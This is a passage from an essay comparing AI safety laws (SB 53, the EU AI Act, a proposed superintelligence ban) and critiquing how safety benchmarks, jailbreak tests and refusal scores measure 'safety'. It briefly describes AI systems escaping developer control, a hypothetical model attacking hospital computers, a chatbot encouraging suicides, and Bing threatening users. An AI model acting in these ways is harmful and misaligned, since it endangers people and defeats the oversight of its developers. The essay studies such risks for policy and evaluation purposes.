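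By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology has to recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and the two terms for developers. This is sensible, because a company that learns to train an equally dangerous model with less computing power would otherwise escape the law. But the review doesn't cover "catastrophic risk", so there is no similar provision for learning that the legislature picked the wrong harms.

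The EU Act also has special duties for the most capable general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. These duties depend on "systemic risk", which covers serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole" that can spread at scale, with no minimum number of deaths. The Act presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 makes the idea easier to apply by listing four risks that signatories must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

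### A list of forbidden traits

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would make certain AI systems illegal whether or not they had hurt anyone. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, defines artificial superintelligence as a system that can either plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity" or "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could do the latter after an easy modification. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, uses the more usual "surpass", but the summary's definition would also ban a system that only equals people.

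The bill also covers systems short of superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six and would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

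Reason objects that this would outlaw AI that already exists, and the sponsors' own statements support the objection. When they introduced the bill, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another forbidden trait. The word "automate" has no qualifier, though people could argue about whether current models "greatly" accelerate research. One evaluator, METR, had recently estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because of AI used in research.

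The sponsors could reply that they meant to cover existing AI. The bill would also pause advanced development until a new federal agency had written rules, and Sanders justified it by pointing to models that had already escaped their developers' control. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) notes that some people in industry and government were also calling for a pause. The sponsors' reply would answer the charge of careless drafting, but a ban on possession is much harsher than a pause. The summary says the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that existing models could be modified to comply. That might work for hacking tools, but it is hard to see how anyone could remove a model's ability to speed up AI research without also ruining its mathematics and programming.

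American legislators have tried lists of traits before. The federal assault weapons ban of 1994 covered rifles with certain combinations of features, such as a folding stock and a bayonet mount, and manufacturers responded by selling similar rifles without them. A developer couldn't evade the AI bill as easily, because it forbids the dangerous ability itself rather than an accessory. But the same ability is often what makes the model useful. The technology think tank ITIF (2026) called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" for this sort of reason, since more capable systems could speed up medical research and lower costs.

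A law that lists banned traits doesn't have to define safety, but it relies more on measurement. Tests can't prove that an ability is absent, so a developer could never be sure of complying. Benchmark scores might also be used as evidence in criminal trials.

By early December 2026 the bill had not become law, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Casar wants the next Congress to pass a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. Its drafters will need to define that term, which, according to Reason, appears once in the present bill without a definition.

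### Sixty deaths, two ways

Suppose one frontier model, made by a large company, is involved in two sets of deaths. In the first, the model evades its developer's control and attacks a hospital group's computers, and 60 patients die in one night. In the second, a chatbot running on the same model encourages 60 users to end their lives, and they die one at a time over a year, in different towns. Assume all these laws are in force and apply where the deaths happen.

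| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | 60 deaths in one night | 60 deaths over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Covered | Not covered |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Starts 1 January 2027 | Covered | Not covered |
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in 2024 | Probably covered | Doubtful |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | In force | Covered | Covered |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Starts December 2027 | Depends on the system's intended use | Probably not, for a general chatbot |
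| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Not passed | Model illegal before anyone died | Same, but not because of the deaths |

SB 53 doesn't cover the second set of deaths, for two reasons. The deaths don't arise from a single incident, and nothing the chatbot does is on the law's list. Even if all 60 users had died on the same evening after a bad software update, the law wouldn't apply, because California treats encouraging suicide as a separate crime from murder and assault, and SB 53 doesn't mention it.

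The difference is even bigger when fewer people are harmed. Apart from catastrophic risk, SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report to the state within 15 days of discovering it. One kind is loss of control of a model "causing death or bodily injury", with no minimum number of victims. If a model escapes and a single patient breaks a wrist as a result, the developer has to report it, but it doesn't have to report any number of separate suicides among users of a model that stays under control and talks to them as it was built to.

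Under the EU Act, by contrast, one person's death counts as a "serious incident", even if an AI system led to it only indirectly. The developer of a model with systemic risk must report serious incidents, so it would have to report the first suicide as soon as it knew of the connection.

In expected deaths, California's choice looks odd. If the hospital attack has a one-in-a-hundred chance of happening in a given year, the comparison is

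0.01 × 60 = 0.6 deaths, against 60

There are still reasons for a safety law to single out catastrophes. A model that escapes once and kills 60 people could kill far more the next time, while a chatbot's effect on each user is limited. Ordinary law also handles single deaths better than catastrophes. A family can sue the company, and a separate California law, SB 243, has required operators of companion chatbots since January 2026 to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. A legislature can address different harms in different statutes without deciding which of them count as "AI safety". But then somebody has to check that the statutes fit together and don't leave out general-purpose assistants that aren't sold as companions.

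### Too vague to enforce?

In the United States, if a legislature leaves a term's meaning open, courts can strike down the law for vagueness. This doctrine rests on the constitutional guarantee of due process. People need fair warning of what is illegal, and police and prosecutors shouldn't be able to decide for themselves what the law prohibits. The Supreme Court held in 1926 that a law is too vague if people of common intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning". Courts are strictest with criminal laws and laws that restrict speech. They are more lenient with business regulation, partly because companies can consult lawyers or ask the regulator.

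The most relevant case is *Johnson v. United States* (2015), which was about a definition of risk. A federal law gave longer sentences to people with previous convictions for violent crimes, including any crime that involved "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". To apply this definition, judges had to imagine an ordinary case of a crime such as attempted burglary and estimate how dangerous it would be. The Supreme Court found this hopelessly uncertain, but it saw no general problem with laws that apply a standard like "substantial risk" to what a person actually did.

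The superintelligence bill, a criminal measure, would be open to a similar challenge. To apply the phrase "could lead to", a jury would have to estimate what a trait might turn into years later. The list of six traits helps if prosecutors can bring charges only under that list, but they would still need to show what counts as "greatly" accelerating research. The bill also covers reckless violations, as Reason points out, so a developer who guessed wrong about a borderline model could face prison without meaning to break the law.

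SB 53 looks much safer from a vagueness challenge. Its penalties are civil, it applies to rich companies with lawyers, and most of its thresholds are numbers. Its weakest part is probably "loss of control", which the law doesn't define. A phrase like "adequate protection" survives because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turns it into rules before punishing anyone, so a plant's owner doesn't have to guess what it requires.

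Companies have used the vagueness argument against AI laws, so far mostly alongside other arguments. X, Elon Musk's social media company, sued in April 2025 over Minnesota's ban on deepfakes meant to influence elections, partly on the grounds that platforms couldn't tell what it prohibited. In December 2025, Musk's AI company, xAI, challenged a California law that requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data. It made claims about vagueness, free speech and trade secrets. A judge refused to block the law, and California has asked an appeals court to uphold that decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

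xAI took a different line in July 2026, when it sued over a Minnesota law against "nudification", the use of AI to make realistic nude images from pictures of clothed people. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists the legal theory as overbreadth, which means that a law restricts too much protected speech. A perfectly clear law can be overbroad. The judge refused an injunction, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue, and xAI has appealed.

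These laws deal with deepfakes, nude images and disclosure, so the suits are weak evidence of how a court would treat a definition of catastrophic risk. They do suggest that defining a narrow harm doesn't prevent litigation. A law can be challenged as too broad as well as too vague, so precise wording doesn't rule out a lawsuit.

### Waiting for evidence

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he wrote that regulation had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress who had urged the veto wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Their position resembles the practice-first view of definitions. Applied to law, that view holds that legislators who act before they understand a technology will probably regulate the wrong thing.

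Colorado shows the harm this can do. In 2024 it passed a law against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. The legislature postponed the law, then repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026 (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026). The new version is due to take effect in January 2027, but *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that its enforcement was suspended in October because of xAI's suit against the old law. Companies spent two years preparing for the original rules, which never took effect and so never protected consumers.

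*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes the best-developed case against waiting. It accepts that evidence is indispensable, but argues that demanding too much of it before acting makes it harder to get. Developers decide what outsiders learn. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also study what is easy to measure. They can easily train a model not to insult a demographic group, but subtler biases in how it describes people are harder to find and tend to survive.

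Disasters without precedent are a further problem. Casper and colleagues mention the space shuttle Challenger, which had nine successful launches before it broke apart on the tenth. Nine launches are reassuring only to someone who doesn't do the sum. If *p* is the chance of losing the shuttle on each launch, the testers' formula for trials without a failure gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/9) ≈ 0.28

So the nine launches by themselves couldn't rule out, with 95 percent confidence, that more than a quarter of launches would fail.

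Casper and colleagues also warn that calls for more evidence have a bad history. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and the fossil fuel industry later made similar arguments about the climate. The comparison is a fair warning about motives, but it doesn't prove that the argument is wrong this time. By 1965 there was already a great deal of evidence that smoking kills, which the industry was denying, whereas nobody has data on human extinction because it hasn't happened.

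Their most useful idea is the distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They argue that a lack of evidence may be a reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to require labels now, because labels produce information and cost little. They list 15 process measures, including registration of models, risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and incident reports. In February 2025 they credited the EU with nine of these in full and the United States with one, an AI safety institute.

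This distinction explains much of what happened in California. SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish documents and report incidents. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, defends the same choice, arguing that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Together, California and New York now require registration, risk assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reports, so the American score has improved.

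The evidence from these reports may not reach many people, though. Casper and colleagues want documents that the public can read in redacted form and that courts can compare. But SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the public will get only an anonymised annual summary, starting in January 2027.

A government can't adopt the measures that Casper and colleagues call "fully risk-agnostic" without making some decision about which risks matter. An incident-reporting law needs a definition of an incident, and the definition determines what evidence anyone will have later. Under SB 53, California's records would include the escaped model and the broken wrist but not the 60 suicides. In a few years, somebody could look at those records and conclude that chatbots rarely contribute to deaths. A process regulation would then have produced the same bias that Casper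 and colleagues describe.

A better approach is to define incidents broadly for reporting and narrowly for punishment. American drug law works roughly like this. A manufacturer must report serious and unexpected reactions to its drug within 15 days, even if it doubts that the drug caused them. Regulators then look for patterns, and only some reports lead to a warning or a withdrawal. An overly broad reporting rule mostly creates extra paperwork, which is less harmful than imprisoning people under an overly broad criminal law. Broad reporting also lets legislators who disagree about the scope of AI safety gather facts that might change some of their minds.

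Congress might stop the states from trying this. A bipartisan draft bill from June 2026, described in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks and bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". SB 53 covers the development, storage, use and deployment of models in a single definition, so lawyers could dispute whether the ban applies to it. If Congress copied California's definition of catastrophic risk and froze state law, the gap in coverage of separate deaths would last at least three more years.

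Broad reporting also has a practical limit. About 14 in 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If 100 million Americans used a chatbot that had no effect on suicide, about 14,000 of them would die by suicide each year, and that total would vary by a hundred or so by chance. A regulator therefore could not detect sixty extra deaths from the total. To find them, it would have to read what the chatbot wrote to individual users who later died and decide which replies counted as encouragement.

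## What do safety benchmarks measure if safety is undefined?

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a rule for scoring a model's answers. It automates the kind of judgment an official makes when reading a chatbot's old messages and deciding which of them encouraged suicide. Developers publish the scores in their reports on new models, and regulators increasingly accept them as evidence.

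Nobody can directly observe a model's safety, just as nobody can directly observe a person's intelligence. Psychologists call such an attribute a construct, and they use "construct validity" for how well a score measures the intended construct. A safety score can lack validity because its makers never decided what they meant by "safe", or because they built the test badly. A better definition would help only with the first problem.

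### From an idea to a number

Social scientists have long measured things that people define differently, such as democracy. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt one of their frameworks to AI. It has four levels:

- the background concept, which is everything that people mean by a term;
- the systematised concept, an explicit definition that ties one of those meanings to things people can observe;
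- the instrument, meaning the procedure for measuring those things;
- the measurements, or scores.

Suppose testers want to measure how much a chatbot demeans social groups. The background concept includes every group and every idea of what is demeaning. To systematise it, they might choose women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and look for particular patterns, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease. Their instrument might be a team of trained annotators with written guidelines. The annotators count these patterns in a sample of the chatbot's replies, and the total is the score.

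People can object to the definition behind this score or to the instrument that computes it. A disabled reader might object that the definition's list leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational". An auditor might find a bug in the instrument that drops one of the patterns from the total. Wallach and colleagues want testers to keep the two debates apart, partly so that people who can't read code can join the one about the definition.

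An unsettled definition of safety causes problems between the first level and the second, but testers don't need the whole field to agree with them there. They can stipulate a definition, as the drafter of a statute does, and publish it so that others can check the test against it.

Machine-learning researchers often skip this step. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotyping, define a stereotype only in general terms. Wallach and colleagues point out that crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype, and they may have disagreed with one another. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, more than half of which rested on a contested definition or none at all. A contested definition is better than none because readers at least know what the score means,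 even if they would have chosen another definition. Slightly less than half of the benchmarks had no argument or evidence that they measured what they claimed to.

*AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) tries to make the missing step routine. It proposes a standard form for describing the patterns testers are looking for, and a worksheet for checking the quality of the completed form.

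### Definitions that testers already have

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, selected using Harding and Kirk-Giannini's Safety Conception. Of these, 81 percent tested only for risks that their makers had specified in advance, such as toxic language, or jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) from a fixed list. Another 33 benchmarks searched for new examples of already anticipated risks. Only two could reveal failures that nobody had foreseen. Just 38 percent of the benchmarks grounded their definitions or measures in an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. Yu and colleagues classified the benchmarks by hand and describe their counts as indicative.

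They also found that 79 percent of the benchmarks reduced safety to a rate of passes and failures. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm, and only 14 of those gave a principled justification for the levels. The other 22 relied on their creators' judgment or on labels from a language model, or gave no reason.

Agreeing on a definition of safety wouldn't make a benchmark's pass rate a measure of risk. Engineers already define risk by both how likely harm is and how severe it would be, and a pass rate measures neither. It shows how often a model failed on prompts that testers chose, which may be very different from how often it fails in use.

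Yu and colleagues show how much information is missing with a rough estimate of legal liability. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo reproduced copyrighted material in 0.6 percent of the relevant tests. They assume that about 1 percent of real queries are attempts of this kind, that 0.2 percent of infringements lead to a lawsuit, that a medium-sized service handles 3.6 million queries a year, and that average damages are $31,591. The expected cost per year is then

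0.006 × 0.01 × 0.002 × 3,600,000 × $31,591 ≈ $14,000

Only the first number comes from a benchmark. The others come from court records, usage data or guesses, and Yu and colleagues trust the result only to the nearest power of ten.

The definition does matter in another example from Yu and colleagues, who tested how chatbots reply to American teenagers in mental health crises. In scenarios about suicide attempts that led to injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both fell short of a good reply 12.5 percent of the time. Yet Yu and colleagues estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol's burden of potential harm was about 14 times Claude Sonnet 5's, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. More testing can't show whether a model's "safety" means its failure rate per conversation or its total burden of potential harm.

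### The same answers, five verdicts

A benchmark's scoring rule can matter more than its questions. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, took five popular benchmarks whose makers had all drawn their lists of harms from the usage policies of major AI companies. Each benchmark consists of a set of prompts and a scorer, which is a language model with instructions for judging replies. Khan and Hadfield-Menell gave all the prompts to 13 open models and had every scorer judge every reply, which produced

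5 sets of prompts × 5 scorers = 25 combinations

Each model answered each prompt only once, so if two scorers gave different results for the same prompts, they had judged the same text differently.

The prompts of a benchmark called ForbiddenQuestions show how large the differences can be:

| Scorer | What makes a reply unsafe | Unsafe rate for the same replies |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | It gives some level of answer | 0.97 |
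| StrongREJECT | It doesn't refuse, and is specific and convincing | About 0.45 |
| HarmEval | It raises an ethical concern | About 0.35 |
| HEx-PHI | It complies with a request that breaks the policy | About 0.29 |
| JailbreakBench | It contains specific harmful details | About 0.12 |

Out of 1,000 replies, the benchmark's own scorer would classify about 970 as unsafe, and JailbreakBench's scorer about 120. A developer could truthfully publish either figure.

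Part of this gap exists because the five teams disagree about what "unsafe" means. Someone who thinks a model shouldn't engage with a forbidden question at all will want something like the first rule, while someone who worries only about usable instructions will want something like the last.

But the wording of the rules doesn't explain everything. StrongREJECT's rule seems to require stronger evidence than HarmEval's, yet its scorer flagged more replies. Perhaps some of the forbidden questions, such as requests for financial advice, can get specific and convincing answers that nobody would find unethical. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer also relies on a small, older language model, and it labeled nearly every reply to the other benchmarks' prompts unsafe too. A judge that can't tell today's replies apart is faulty under any definition of safety. Khan and Hadfield-Menell changed the judge,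 its instructions and its threshold together, so they can't say how much each contributed. Giving one judge all five sets of instructions would help separate differences in definition from the effects of a bad judge.

Over the whole experiment, changing the scorer typically moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did. The median standard deviation was 0.155 for scorers and 0.099 for prompts. But scorers mattered more for only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison only suggestive because the sample is small.

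A buyer may care more about which model is safer than about the rate. Khan and Hadfield-Menell excluded the ForbiddenQuestions scorer from their ranking comparison because it barely distinguished between models. Google's Gemma 2 was among the three safest models in every combination, and two models modified to stop refusing requests were always among the four least safe. The order in the middle was much less stable. One model adapted for finance moved across nine positions, and another finance model and a medical one each moved across six. A bank or hospital choosing between specialised models could get a different answer from each benchmark.

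Khan and Hadfield-Menell also checked whether benchmarks agree about particular kinds of harm. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. If two benchmarks really measure privacy, their privacy rankings should resemble each other more than either resembles the same benchmark's ranking for another harm, such as fraud.

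Only four of ten categories met this standard. Fraud did best, with an average correlation of 0.84 between benchmarks, against 0.81 between fraud and other categories within one benchmark. Adult content, physical harm and economic harm passed by less than 0.01, while illegal activity, malware and financial advice narrowly failed. Three categories did far worse:

- hate, harassment and violence: 0.39 between benchmarks, 0.72 within one;
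- political campaigning: 0.37 between benchmarks, 0.76 within one;
- privacy: 0.29 between benchmarks, 0.69 within one.

Even the good results are less reassuring than they look. If fraud rankings resemble rankings for quite different harms almost as closely as they resemble other fraud rankings, the tests may mostly be measuring a general readiness to refuse. A better definition could help in the weak categories. Many of the prompts that divided the scorers were borderline, such as a question about how surveillance cameras can be used to obtain private information. Some scorers penalised any substantial explanation, while others penalised only step-by-step instructions. People could agree on a written rule for such cases before anyone runs a test.

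Khan and Hadfield-Menell describe the analysis by category as exploratory, which is appropriate with only 13 models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that correlations from a small group of models can be misleading. It compares safety tests for AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Among the first seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless behaviour tended to be worse at avoiding harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of random selections of seven models from the 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

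### Labels that cover several things

Two tests with the same label may not measure the same thing. For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models. Tests of abilities such as reasoning usually ranked the models in a similar order. Tests of "refusal", "bias" or "safety detection" often ranked them differently from other tests with the same label, and some correlations were negative.

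Sharing a format predicted agreement between tests better than sharing a subject did. Desai and colleagues distinguished between multiple-choice tests, tests with one exact answer, and tests with free replies graded by a language model. In their statistical analysis, sharing a format had about twice the effect of sharing a subject. When they used only two categories, tests graded by a language model and all others, sharing a subject no longer predicted agreement. Two teams could define bias the same way and still get different rankings because one used multiple choice.

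BBQ, a popular bias test, has a different fault, which is that a model can lose accuracy through poor reasoning as well as bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy resembled rankings on reasoning tests more than rankings on other bias tests. The problem doesn't come from disagreement about what bias is, since hardly anyone would defend the answer "John". BBQ also has a separate bias score, but companies more often report accuracy, and Desai and colleagues found that it is often the only bias result they give for a new model.

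If the makers of two bias tests don't specify what they mean by "bias", an outsider can't tell whether a low correlation between the tests comes from a fault in one of them or from the two measuring different things. Safety may also have several parts that don't rise and fall together.

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined whether one part of safety, a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, could be measured on its own. They used results for 81 models from HELM Safety, a Stanford suite that averages several tests into one score. Four of its datasets seemed suitable, but on three of them the models passed 92 to 94 percent of items on average, so the results hardly distinguished between models. That left HarmBench, where the pass rate was 67 percent.

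The HarmBench score appears to reflect more than one tendency. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the results and tried to predict which of the benchmark's 398 items each model would pass. One number per model should be enough if a single tendency lay behind the score, but three numbers did clearly better. They represented how the model handled direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The copyright items stood out most, probably because a model can recite a song only if it memorised the words in training, whatever its willingness to refuse.

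The HarmBench average can therefore hide large differences. There are 100 copyright items and 298 others. Suppose each item is simply a pass or a fail. Model A passes all the others and recites every protected text, while model B refuses every copyright request but complies with 100 dangerous ones. Both score

298 / 398 ≈ 75 percent

It would help to define refusal of dangerous requests, rather than AI safety as a whole. Someone with that definition would probably have put the copyright items in a separate test. Part of the problem would remain, because even without those items, two numbers predicted the results better than one.

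OpenAI and Anthropic models with similar overall scores differed noticeably on 13 items. When Stewart and colleagues instead compared models with similar scores on the same type of item, only one item still showed a noticeable difference. The use of an overall average may have created most of the apparent differences, but Stewart and colleagues don't rule out real ones. They had only 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic, and two language models did all the grading.

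A score can deliberately combine unlike things. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which doctors use to rate newborns on five signs that need not be correlated. If safety means freedom from several kinds of unacceptable harm, a combined score makes sense, but somebody has to decide how much each kind counts. In a plain average, each kind is weighted by its number of test items, even if nobody intended that. HarmBench has 100 items on copyright and 56 on chemical and biological harm, so copyright counts for nearly twice as much, a weighting that few people on any side of the AI safety debate would have chosen.

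### Mistakes under any definition

Some benchmarks have faults that people could find without thinking about safety. R-Judge, one of the tests in Wang and colleagues' study, contains 571 records of what AI agents did, and a model has to say whether each record is unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines precision (the share of the records the model flags that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model flags).

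About 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe. A program that answers "unsafe" every time, without reading anything, has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527. Its score is

F1 = 2 × (0.527 × 1) / (0.527 + 1) ≈ 0.69

Five of the 21 real models that Wang and colleagues tested scored less than this, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. Balanced accuracy corrects this problem. It averages the success rates on safe and unsafe records, so the program scores 0.5, the same as tossing a coin.

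Poor statistics are another common fault. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites a finding that only 16 percent of 445 benchmark articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. The survey also found no protocol that covers several aspects of safety and that testers apply consistently to the leading models. Agreeing on a definition could help to produce a common protocol, but a common protocol can also spread an error, as it would have if everyone had adopted R-Judge's F1 score.

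AgentHarm, another test in Wang and colleagues' study, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. By this measure the small Llama 3.1 8B was the safest of 18 models, yet it was the second worst at resisting malicious instructions hidden in its tools' output, and on R-Judge it recognised only 4 percent of harmless records as harmless. AgentHarm's score doesn't separate refusing a task from trying and failing, so a model may do well because it is incompetent. Better statistics can't settle whether that counts as safety, because the answer depends on the definition. Under the engineers' definition, it can, since a system that can't do harm poses little risk. But predicting how a more capable successor will behave requires a test that records refusals separately.

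### Two kinds of safetywashing

A forum post called *Safetywashing* introduces the word as an AI counterpart to greenwashing, which it illustrates with an oil company that pays for a two-acre butterfly preserve and then spends millions advertising it. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses the word more narrowly, to mean presenting general improvements in a model's capabilities as progress on safety.

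Ren and colleagues tested how many safety benchmarks make this possible. They collected the scores of dozens of models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and gave each model a single capability score, calculated to best summarise the differences between the models. This score accounted for about 70 percent of the variation among chat models. They then compared it with the models' safety scores, arranged so that higher always meant safer.

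| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get round safeguards | −0.31 |
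| Sycophancy test | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks rose closely with model capability, so a developer could raise them simply by training a bigger model. On some of the others, more capable models did worse.

A small example shows how this can happen. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 percent of the time when it says it is 70 percent sure. Testers often measure calibration with the Brier score, for which lower is better. If a model always states the same confidence *c* and is right with frequency *p*, its score is

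Brier score = (*p* − *c*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term of the Brier score is the calibration error, and the second shrinks as accuracy rises above 50 percent. A model that is right 60 percent of the time and always gives 60 percent as its confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is right 90 percent of the time and always gives 100 percent as its confidence is overconfident, yet it gets a better score of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. Among the chat models that Ren and colleagues compared, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure based only on the first term had a correlation of 0.20. People who agreed on what calibration means could therefore still have chosen the wrong formula to measure it.

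Ren and colleagues responded by defining AI safety, for machine-learning research, as a set of goals that experiments can separate from general gains in capability. This is a proposal about the field, and it would work badly as a definition of a safe system. If sharper vision stops a self-driving car from hitting pedestrians, the car is safer, even though it is also more capable. The proposal makes more sense as a rule for giving credit. If a problem will shrink anyway as models grow, safety researchers may do more good by working on something else. Oddly, the definition means a topic can drop out of AI safety when a new generation of models arrives. Ren and colleagues accept this, and describe safety properties as a changing set of aims.

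Their figures describe the models of 2024, but the general pattern has held up since. In Desai and colleagues' larger study, tests of ethics and bias still correlated more strongly with tests of capability than with one another. The new finding is that one score from a benchmark can track capability while another barely does. Wang and colleagues calculated two scores from the same R-Judge answers. Balanced accuracy had a correlation of 0.71 with a standard test of general knowledge, while the share of harmless records that a model recognised as harmless had a correlation of only 0.16. Researchers don't have to accept Ren and colleagues' definition to follow their advice, which is to publish every new safety test's correlation with capability.

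People also complain of safetywashing when companies use talk of safety to resist regulation. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) describes companies deploying apparently protective technologies that also shape the terms of government oversight and favour voluntary standards under industry control. The two kinds of safetywashing can occur together, since a company whose safety scores rose because its model became more capable can cite them as proof that it needs no regulator. They need different responses, because a statistician can check whether a score tracks capability, but a company can use even a valid score as an excuse to avoid a law. A technology that a company promotes for selfish reasons may still protect people.

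### The people who build the tests

Some benchmark developers have doubts too. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five of them for *Between Rigor and Reality*. One said that companies often publicise safety benchmarks as part of a public relations campaign. Those in industry said they didn't rely on published benchmarks to evaluate their own products. They used attacks by testers, records of real conversations and user complaints, and kept changing their methods.

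The five developers disagreed about what to do when the people who label test items can't agree. One had organised repeated training sessions and discussions for mental health experts, who struggled to agree on what was harmful even within their own field. Another thought disagreement was part of the subject, since stereotypes differ around the world, and wanted benchmarks to record the range of opinion. Either could be right, depending on why the experts disagree. A clearer definition will help if they understood the question differently. But if they disagree about what is harmful, training them until they agree hides a fact that the benchmark should report. Testers could find out which it is by giving the experts a written definition and seeing how much disagreement remains.

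Only one of the five regularly updated a benchmark. This developer gave each set of prompts an expiry date because public prompts can end up in the data companies use to train new models. Another had planned to maintain a benchmark but lost the incentive because they never learned whether anyone used it.

Li and colleagues conclude that top-down approaches like Wallach and colleagues' are too inflexible. They prefer an approach which they call bricolage, in which testers may start from a theory but keep adjusting their methods to what happens when people use the system. This is close to the practice-first view. A study of five people, recruited mostly through professional contacts, can't show that bricolage works better. The two approaches are also closer than they sound, since Wallach and colleagues expect testers to revise a definition that proves impractical. The bigger difficulty is that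 companies rarely show their internal tests to outsiders, so nobody else could check a definition that emerged from those tests, even if it fit real use well.

When safety has no explicit definition, a convenient tool can stand in for one. Branford and Kraft give the example of Perspective API, a program that rates how toxic text is. It became an accepted standard through a popular benchmark, despite known biases, and is due to shut down. HarmEval used it to select prompts, keeping those it rated as highly toxic. But a toxic prompt does not necessarily make clear what a harmful reply would be, and in Khan and Hadfield-Menell's experiment, scorers disagreed more about replies to HarmEval's prompts than about replies to those from StrongREJECT, JailbreakBench or HEx-PHI.

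Lawmakers who rely on benchmark scores risk adopting choices like this without noticing. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with standardised protocols, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell warn that such requirements leave developers free to choose the prompts, scorer and threshold. They want developers to publish the judge, its instructions and the threshold, explain these choices, and report how the result changes under reasonable alternatives. They don't want governments to impose one benchmark. Under their proposal, a developer that advertised an unsafe rate of 12 percent would also have to disclose that other scorers gave rates of 29, 35 or 45 percent for the same replies.

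## How much AI safety work is being done, and does the answer depend on the definition?

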